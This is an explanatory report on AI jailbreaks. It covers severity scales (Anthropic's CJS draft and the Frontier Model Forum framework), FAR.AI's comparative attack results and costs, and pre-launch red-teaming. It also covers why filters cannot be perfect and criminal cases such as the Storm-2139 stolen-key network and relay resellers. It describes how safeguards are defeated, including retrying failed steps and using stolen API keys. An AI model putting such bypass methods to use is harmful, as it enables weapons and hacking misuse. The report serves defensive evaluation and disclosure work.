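A harmful answer can appear in a log without anyone having got round a filter. In the previous section's invented example, the classifier at its medium threshold missed five of every 100 harmful requests, and none of those five needed a trick. Anthropic distinguishes such lapses from cases in which someone deliberately words a request to deceive the classifier. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check whether the filter normally stops the same question in plain words. If it does, the wording probably got the request through. If it doesn't, the filter has a general weakness that any user could run into, including one who meant no harm.

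Revealing a system prompt doesn't count as a bypass either, since Anthropic, for example, doesn't try to prevent it. Nor does the homework helper's answer about a rum cocktail, which broke the developer's rule but none of the provider's.

Bypasses that reach only the safety margin are harder to classify. Suppose a reader gets round the block on questions about final chapters, but only to find out how many pages one of them has. She has got past the filter without learning anything it was there to protect. Anthropic counts this as a jailbreak, though only a minor one.

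### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach into what its classifiers block. A *minor* jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, but not the core harmful behaviour. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour and little else. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who needs several kinds of help will get only one. A *universal* jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

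When a provider moves the margin, the same request can be classified differently. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, and many questions about symptoms and schoolwork stopped triggering a block. Getting one of those questions past the filter in July counted as a minor jailbreak, but by September asking it was ordinary use.

People also disagree about how much a jailbreak must unblock to be universal. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the security of AI models, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). In the Anthropic tests described in the previous section, red-teamers sought one method that would get the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. A method that worked on seven of the eight would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's.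 The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposes grades of universality instead of a single cut-off. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) distinguishes techniques that work for one prompt, for many in a domain, and for many across several domains. A claim that testers found "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little without the threshold they used.

The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on the model's capability, not just the jailbreak's breadth. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give an attacker nothing that a search engine wouldn't, while a narrow jailbreak of a very capable one could reveal an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use. In June 2026, Anthropic called the bypass reported in Fable 5 "narrow, non-universal", but the US government took it seriously enough to restrict the model.

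### Anthropic's draft scale

After that dispute, Anthropic argued that the industry needed an agreed way to describe severity, so that providers would know which findings to fix first and governments would know when to act. Software security has long had such a standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a counterpart for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to give selected organisations access to its most capable cyber models for defensive work.

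The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one, so it would be misleading to average the levels or treat a CJS-4 as equal to two CJS-2s.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

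- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who has to pick the one working answer out of ten still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.
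- *Breadth of capability gain* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
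- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that required an expert prompter and produced material useful only to beginners in hacking would score low on both. One that required only a simple sentence and produced expert-level hacking material would score high on both.

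Assessors normally add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a hidden critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

Capability gain is the exception because if it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old method of inserting database commands into a web form, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

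#### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the rule about existing tools with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. In its first scenario, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. In the second, someone jailbreaks a present-day model into doing essentially the same thing. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the level drops to CJS-0.

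This makes sense for a measure of added danger, but a rating can go out of date even if nobody fixes the filter. A jailbreak rated high in July may deserve a lower rating by December because a free tool now offers the same help. The provider's filter may still have the same hole, and a more capable model with that hole could give attackers a new advantage.

Anthropic counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models may therefore score lower, because attackers have a new alternative. This is partly justified, since *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to another. But if every provider measured its failures against its rivals' failures, a low seriousness rating could reflect poor filters across the field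 as much as the quality of the provider's own filter.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum wants a standard that works across providers. It labelled the document version 1.0 but considers it a work in progress. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

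The Forum's design closely resembles Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware remarks on the similarity but has no confirmation that Anthropic was involved in the Forum's version. It also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. The Forum groups them into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use), and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

| Forum axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
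|---|---|---|
| Capability gains (severity) | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as a model without safeguards could manage |
| Capability scope (severity) | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment (likelihood) | A knowledgeable person has to keep steering the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
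| Ease of discovery (likelihood) | Takes very large spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up and use it |

The Forum gives capability gain more influence than Anthropic does. According to Tom's Hardware, the gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score, so a jailbreak that adds little can't be rated high for being public and easy to use, nor can one that adds a great deal be rated low for being hard to use. Anthropic simply adds the scores once the gain is above zero, so a jailbreak with a slight gain can get most of its points from being easy to use and widely known. The Forum's rule seems better if the aim is to rank jailbreaks by the danger they add.

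However, the two ends of the Forum's gain axis use different baselines, since a zero is relative to other tools and a three is relative to an unprotected model. A jailbreak that completely removes a mediocre model's safeguards could therefore qualify for either score, because it matches what the unprotected model can do but adds nothing to what attackers already have. The framework's emphasis on existing tools suggests a score of zero, but a final version ought to settle such cases.

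The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful and that the provider shouldn't ignore it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better. In that case, the provider should handle the jailbreak through its normal policies and security ratings.

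### One case under both schemes

In an invented case, a company sells a code review tool built on a hosted model. Someone posts a prompt on a public forum that makes the tool write a working attack on one old flaw in a photo gallery plug-in for websites. Free hacking tools already include the same attack. The prompt works on the first try, a beginner can use it, and the attack runs by itself once started. The prompt doesn't work for any other flaw.

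Another version of the case is set earlier, when nobody knew about the flaw, millions of websites used the plug-in, and only an outstanding expert could have found it. Everything else is the same.

| Axis | CJS, old flaw | Forum, old flaw | CJS, unknown flaw | Forum, unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0; scoring stops | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Not scored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
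| Ease of use | Not scored | 3 | High | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Not scored | 3 | Full marks | 3 |
| Outcome | CJS-0 | 6 of 12 points, but the zero gain keeps the rating down | Above CJS-0, with grounds for raising the level further | 9 of 12 points, and the high gain keeps the rating up |

The Forum's gain score of 3 for the unknown flaw assumes that the answer is as good as the unprotected model's. Both schemes treat the old flaw as unimportant for the same reason. Both also give the unknown flaw no points for breadth, although millions of websites are exposed to it, because breadth measures how many kinds of work the technique unlocks. The number of potential victims can therefore affect the rating only through capability gain or an assessor's decision to raise the level. Anthropic explicitly allows assessors to raise the level for a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

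For the company that sells the tool, the two versions differ less than their ratings do. In both, its product wrote attack code for a stranger, the request went through its account, and the provider forbids that use.

### Where the ratings fail a developer

Both schemes rate a jailbreak by the danger it adds to the world, and they cover only cybersecurity. Suppose someone gets the homework helper to produce sexually explicit text and a ten-year-old reads it. This is a real bypass, because Anthropic's rules forbid such text, but neither scheme covers it. Extending the schemes to sexual content wouldn't help. The internet is full of such text, so the capability gain would be zero and the bypass would be rated CJS-0, even though parents would be furious with the company.

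Even within cybersecurity, neither scheme accounts for the product in which the jailbreak happens. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. The same jailbreak has very different consequences in each, depending on what data the model can reach and what it can do. CNAS comes a little closer with an axis called depth, which separates techniques that work for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task. But depth still describes the technique and doesn't cover what a particular agent can access, such as the company's payroll.

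CVSS has the same limitation, and Resilient Cyber argues that years of experience with it should make people cautious. Many organisations, including US federal agencies, used CVSS scores to decide which software flaws to fix first, but the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It says the US cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that uses more context. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip adding their own context to jailbreak ratings, as they did with CVSS.

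The jailbreak schemes improve on a bare severity score by including how easily attackers can find and use a technique, but they have no axis for whether anyone is using it. A developer who receives a rating would do well to ask for the axis scores and the date as well as the overall level. A technique that scores high on discoverability and ease of use may soon appear in the developer's own product, even if its capability gain is zero.

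### Who should do the grading?

Despite these faults, a common scale is worth having. Without one, the same finding can look serious or trivial depending on who describes it. 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of weaknesses in AI models, already scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and providers a technique affects, how flexibly it works across subjects, and how dangerous the output is. The score doesn't account for whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A prompt that drew familiar tutorial material out of every major model could therefore score high on 0DIN's scale and still be rated CJS-0. If two providers use different scales, a developer can't easily compare their reports.

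A shared scale still leaves open who applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that providers grade reports about their own products, often by criteria they don't publish, and have reason to play the results down. Providers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. A written record of a known danger might also help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper recounts that in October 2025 he emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

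Providers have an incentive to underrate findings, but these arguments and one unanswered email don't show that they routinely do so. Publishing the criteria makes that harder, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and providers to publish how often they overrule one. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house outside the companies that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected provider and coordinate disclosure. Software security has had a body with a similar role since 1988.

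Others would give the job to a different organisation. CNAS wants the US government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and judge their severity. Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would move the work to an established security organisation, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Most of these proposals come from people with a stake in the outcome. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers, and a founding member of the OWASP project wrote the Resilient Cyber article.

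Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a level but not lower it offers some protection against a provider that wants to understate a finding. But the rule applies only after the axes have been scored, and a provider that scores capability gain as zero never reaches that step, so that score most needs an outside check. In principle, a checker can simply give the same task to rival models and existing tools and see whether they can do it, but the checker first needs to know the technique. Anthropic's practice on sharing techniques differs by subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers who submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 may also report them to other affected providers. For chemical and biological weapons, both Anthropic and OpenAI require researchers in their reward programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements, which may prevent them from showing the technique to anyone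 who could check the grade.

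## How much effort does it take to defeat the filters?

The rating schemes grade a jailbreak that someone has already found. They don't measure how long an attacker would have to search for one, and that time depends heavily on the provider. In 2026 tests, finding a universal jailbreak for one leading model cost about $58 in API fees, while specialists spent thousands of hours on another model without finding one.

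### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI compared four providers' flagship models in July 2026. The team started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

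FAR.AI tested the models on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests, and outside experts helped make sure these had little legitimate use. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose. When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without an attack, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

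Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24. FAR.AI then tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal in that domain if it worked on three quarters of them.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
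|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model or domain, so an attacker who did so might do better. Expertise mostly helped where random search already worked.

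Software graded the answers, and its mistakes probably made the weaker models look safer than they were. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the software counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. Nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers were correct, so the counts measure how often safeguards failed, and some of those failures may not have given an attacker anything useful.

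### What the prices include

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker who wants just one jailbreak also has to pay to confirm that it works reliably, and gains little from finding ten variations on the same idea. Allowing for both, Timm and colleagues estimate that a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks costs $206, or $954 if the attacker fully tests every candidate instead of screening them cheaply first. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same model and domain, using the simple average. These estimates differ by a factor of 40, although the order of the four models stayed the same in every calculation.

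The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working across every domain. But under the paper's definition, a universal jailbreak has to work in only one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

All of these estimates cover only the API fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out working time and accounts lost to suspension. A provider that charges more per request will also look harder to attack, even if its filters are no better. Most importantly, the estimates measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Once someone posts a working one on a forum, others pay almost nothing to use it until the provider blocks it.

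### Differences between domains

FAR.AI also recorded how often each provider blocked the undisguised requests before the model began to answer. The ranges in the table cover both the technical and the openly harmful requests.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81–100% | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Chemical | 100% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 39% |
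| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 6–11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 81–94% | 0% | 0% |

All four providers blocked most biology requests before the model answered, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any model. Google and SpaceXAI blocked none of the cyber requests in advance, and both of their models had universal jailbreaks in that domain. This pattern fits FAR.AI's advice to use several independent layers, but advance blocking doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI blocked few chemistry or explosives requests in advance, yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in those domains, so its training or its checks on answers must have stopped them.

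A newer model isn't necessarily safer in every domain. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

Fable 5's perfect record partly reflects how much Anthropic was blocking. FAR.AI sent only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have ranked first. FAR.AI also finished testing before Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August.

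### What a score of zero means

FAR.AI's collection may contain universal attacks even if 1,000 random draws from it find none. If a share *p* of the attacks are universal, the chance that all 1,000 draws miss them is (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* were 1%, this chance would be about 0.004%, so the true share is almost certainly smaller. At 0.3%, the chance rises to 5%, which makes 0.3% the upper limit at the 95% confidence level. In a collection of 100 million attacks, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal attacks.

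The $14,200 figure expresses this limit in money. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker needs about 330 draws on average to find one, and FAR.AI multiplied that number by the cost of testing each candidate. Nobody measured $14,200 as the cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology. Because $14,200 is an average, some attackers would spend much less, and about one in four would succeed within the first 100 draws.

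The first round could also have discarded a good attack. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing a test on eight requests, or about 20% if the software misses successes as often as the manual check found.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI sampled. FAR.AI left out attacks that repeatedly adjust to the model's responses because they cost too much to run on this scale, although it considers them particularly effective against strong defences. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of mostly older models, gives an idea of how much difference such attacks can make. Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 out of 100 for resistance to two fixed collections of attacks, but 20 when the attack adapted to its answers. GPT-5 fell from 99 and 97 to 75, while Claude 4.5 still scored 96.

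In the same comparison, two open models from the Qwen family scored about 99, higher than every commercial model. But a developer who hosts an open model gets no provider-side filter with it, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it to refuse less. A high score for resisting jailbreaks therefore doesn't show how well the model is protected in use.

### Tests before launch

OpenAI disclosed universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol four days before the week in which FAR.AI tested the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its full ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

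This is compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero, because UK AISI had much better access. Its testers could read the reasoning of the system that decides whether to block an answer, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees none of this, so "within hours" is not an estimate of how long an outsider would need. UK AISI's result does show that GPT-5.6 Sol had weaknesses that FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks didn't find, at least until OpenAI fixed the reported ones.

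Other tests of the two strongest providers' safeguards involved far more effort than FAR.AI's:

| Who tested what | Effort | Result | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search, on GPT-5.6 | Over 700,000 hours of chip time | The best attack completed 10% of hacking tasks before fixes and none afterwards | OpenAI |
| Four private organisations, on GPT-5.6 | More than a month | OpenAI says it dealt with every finding before launch | OpenAI |
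| UK AISI, on GPT-5.6 | Several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
| The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, on Fable 5 | Thousands of hours in total | No universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, on the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ | An estimated 1,736 hours | One high-risk vulnerability | Anthropic |

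UK AISI is publicly funded, and Anthropic paid the bounty participants. But in every row, the company that made the safeguards also published the result. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering one.

The 700,000 hours of chip time equal about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI ran its best attack on CyberGym, a test of practical hacking skills. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. The attacks on Claude Opus 4 described earlier greatly reduced that model's ability, but this one had almost no effect, so developers can't count on a bypass to make the answers worse. The later success rate of zero shows only that OpenAI could block this attack, which it had studied for that purpose.

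Anthropic reported the tests on Fable 5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, when it had every reason to stress the strength of its safeguards. It gave one total for all the testers, so readers cannot tell whether UK AISI spent as long on Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6, or had the same access. Anthropic also wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and past experience supports this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading developers, Davies reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, although better safeguards had made the attacks much harder.

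Bounty programmes add less public evidence than their number suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a programme found nothing or its findings stayed private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting security flaws. These are also the two companies whose models did badly in FAR.AI's comparison, but four companies are too few to establish a connection.

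OpenAI also reports different results by domain. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of those about cyberattacks.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

A provider can report excellent safety results for a model that fails under attack, because most users never attack it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures this with the "resilience gap", the drop in a model's safety score when testers try to jailbreak it. All 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than in ordinary use.

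The gap should be read alongside the original score. If one model falls from 95 to 80 and another from 60 to 58, the second has the smaller gap but is less safe in both conditions. Results also depend on which attacks the testers choose. In February 2026 MLCommons published a systematic method for choosing them, because organisations had been using informal collections and were in effect running different tests under the same name. It published no new scores with the method, but the problem the method addresses helps explain why rankings disagree. *aiXamine* placed Grok 4.1 above Gemini 3, while FAR.AI placed Grok 4.5 below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

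The filters that cloud companies sell to developers have had less public testing. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, an early comparison, covers three unnamed platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing protection, and it finished its tests before 10 March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's products. They still illustrate the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms well. Unit 42 put the same language model behind all three platforms, set every filter to its strictest level, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before.

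| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked on input | Harmless prompts blocked on input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions, which would have made it unsuitable for a homework helper. Platform 2 caught far more attacks than Platform 1 with hardly any more false alarms, so it probably had a better classifier and not just a stricter threshold.

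The answer filters blocked only two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. In many cases the model had already declined the request, so there was nothing to block. But Unit 42 also found harmful answers that the filters let through. A developer who sees few blocks from an answer filter therefore can't tell whether the model is producing few harmful answers or the filter is missing them.

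### Why no filter can be perfect

Two theoretical papers give reasons to think that better engineering will never produce a filter that catches everything. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no procedure can correctly decide whether every possible output contains forbidden content. They assume a model that can follow any instructions for transforming text, much as a computer can run any program, and it is a long-established result that no program can predict what every other program will do. They add that a knowledgeable person can assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, each of which would pass a filter that judges answers separately.

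*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. This is the normal situation, since providers want filters that take little compute to run. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that there can be models for which no such filter can distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the model itself can interpret them.

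Both results have limits in practice. The 2023 argument rules out a filter that never makes a mistake, but a provider can err on the side of caution by blocking whatever the filter can't interpret. Assembling an answer from permitted parts also takes knowledge that a beginner lacks. The 2025 proof shows that such models can exist, but not that any commercial model is one of them. It also covers only filters that work outside the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now use probes that read the model's internal activations, and the proof doesn't establish whether those can work.

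Providers accept that they can't stop every jailbreak. Jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented, but their occurrence and consequences can be reduced", according to a draft international standard quoted by MLCommons. Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very demanding in effort, and to detect successful ones quickly through monitoring. A serious hacking attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

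An unreliable jailbreak hinders a long attack only if failure has consequences. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and the jailbreak for each step works nine times out of ten. If a single failure ends the attempt, the attacker completes all 50 steps about once in 200 attempts. If the attacker can repeat failed steps, the whole attack takes about 56 tries instead of 50, which is too small a difference to deter anyone. Filters therefore need to be backed by account monitoring, which developers can weaken without noticing, for example by letting a blocked user open a new account and retry the failed step.

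Making a provider's filters harder to defeat helps that provider's customers more than it helps the world as a whole, because attackers can switch models. A person looking for help with a weapon will tend to end up at the model that is easiest to break, so a developer who builds on a better-protected model will probably see fewer such people. This doesn't help against people interested in the developer's particular product, such as a bored pupil or a journalist testing a company's claims.

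### Choosing a provider on this evidence

If a product could attract people who want help with weapons or hacking, FAR.AI's July results give its developer good reason to prefer Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An August ranking by the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A difference this large is unlikely to be an accident of one test.

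It may not last, however, because all four companies had released newer models by December 2026. That month Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models privately for AI developers, launched a self-funded public tracker that covers some of the newer models. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker also ranks. According to iAfrica, the tracker's results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A developer should therefore attach a date and a model version to any claim about filter strength, and look for new results after each upgrade.

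Most products face more ordinary problems than weapons, and resistance to misuse in one area doesn't carry over to the other. To forecast everyday violations for its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final answer in each, and used software to label the results. It predicted that 0.07% of answers from the model itself would contain disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The rates are low and the labels are imprecise, but the predicted rate rose in a model that withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks.

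At 0.07%, a service that handles 2,000 requests a day would produce one or two such answers daily. A homework helper should see far fewer, since its users mostly ask about schoolwork, but its developer has to meet a stricter standard than OpenAI's rules for adults. OpenAI describes extra limits on sexual content and gore for under-18s in ChatGPT, its own app. A company that builds a children's product through the API should not assume that it gets them too.

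## How have criminals used other companies' accounts and applications to evade the filters?

Unlike the testers above, criminals often avoid opening their own accounts. Some use a stolen API key, so their requests appear under an honest company's name. Others pay a middleman who already has access to the model. Either way, the provider's account monitoring attributes the requests to the wrong party.

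### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was generating prohibited content with API keys that belonged to paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through this service. Its investigation found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

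Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes three roles in the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Creators built the tools for bypassing the safeguards. Middlemen, whom Microsoft calls "providers", adapted these tools and sold them on, often at several price levels. Users then made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further.

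The network's members used stolen keys to get past the account check, then used the tools to get past the content checks. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images this way. It also lists seven unnamed users, three of whom gained access unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A developer therefore can't count on the provider's content filters to reveal a stolen key, because the thief may only want free use of the model.

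According to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The filings became public on 10 January 2025 and showed that a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four people who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case of criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against one of these two, who lives in Illinois, but can bring them again.

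The complaint cites laws against computer hacking, racketeering, trademark abuse and the circumvention of copyright protections, and makes two claims under Virginia law. Because the named defendants live abroad, Microsoft also had to explain why a Virginia court should hear the case. It argued, among other things, that the defendants had chosen to use American companies' services, including some based in Virginia.

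Little of this has been tested in court. The judge granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction to allow the seizure, but did not rule on whether anyone was liable. Microsoft's evidence that the seizure hurt the network is mostly the reaction of its members, who blamed one another in their chat channels and in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users that was potentially stealing millions from Azure. If true, the network would be far larger than the group Microsoft sued, but the sender was trying to incriminate others, and Microsoft did not confirm the figures.

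The July 2026 version of Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* still describes the outcome as a court-ordered seizure that cut off the group's income. It mentions arrests in Nigeria in one of Microsoft's other cases and prison sentences in Egypt in another, but no arrest or judgment in this one. Law360's page on the case shows no outcome either. So the public account of who did what is still based on Microsoft's allegations.

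Microsoft sued the people who used the keys, and in its complaint it described the keys' owners as legitimate customers. It didn't mention in its announcement who paid for the images.

### The market in resold access

A larger trade sells ordinary access to language models far below official prices. Matt Lenhard's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (2026) describes services called relays, which forward their customers' requests to American models through accounts or applications they have found a way to use. One package offered the equivalent of $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan.

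Lenhard's conversion of this into "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent" can't be right, because nobody would pay a dollar for 13 cents' worth of usage. The 0.13 appears to be the price in yuan of one dollar's usage. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the whole package costs about $60, or less than two cents per dollar of usage.

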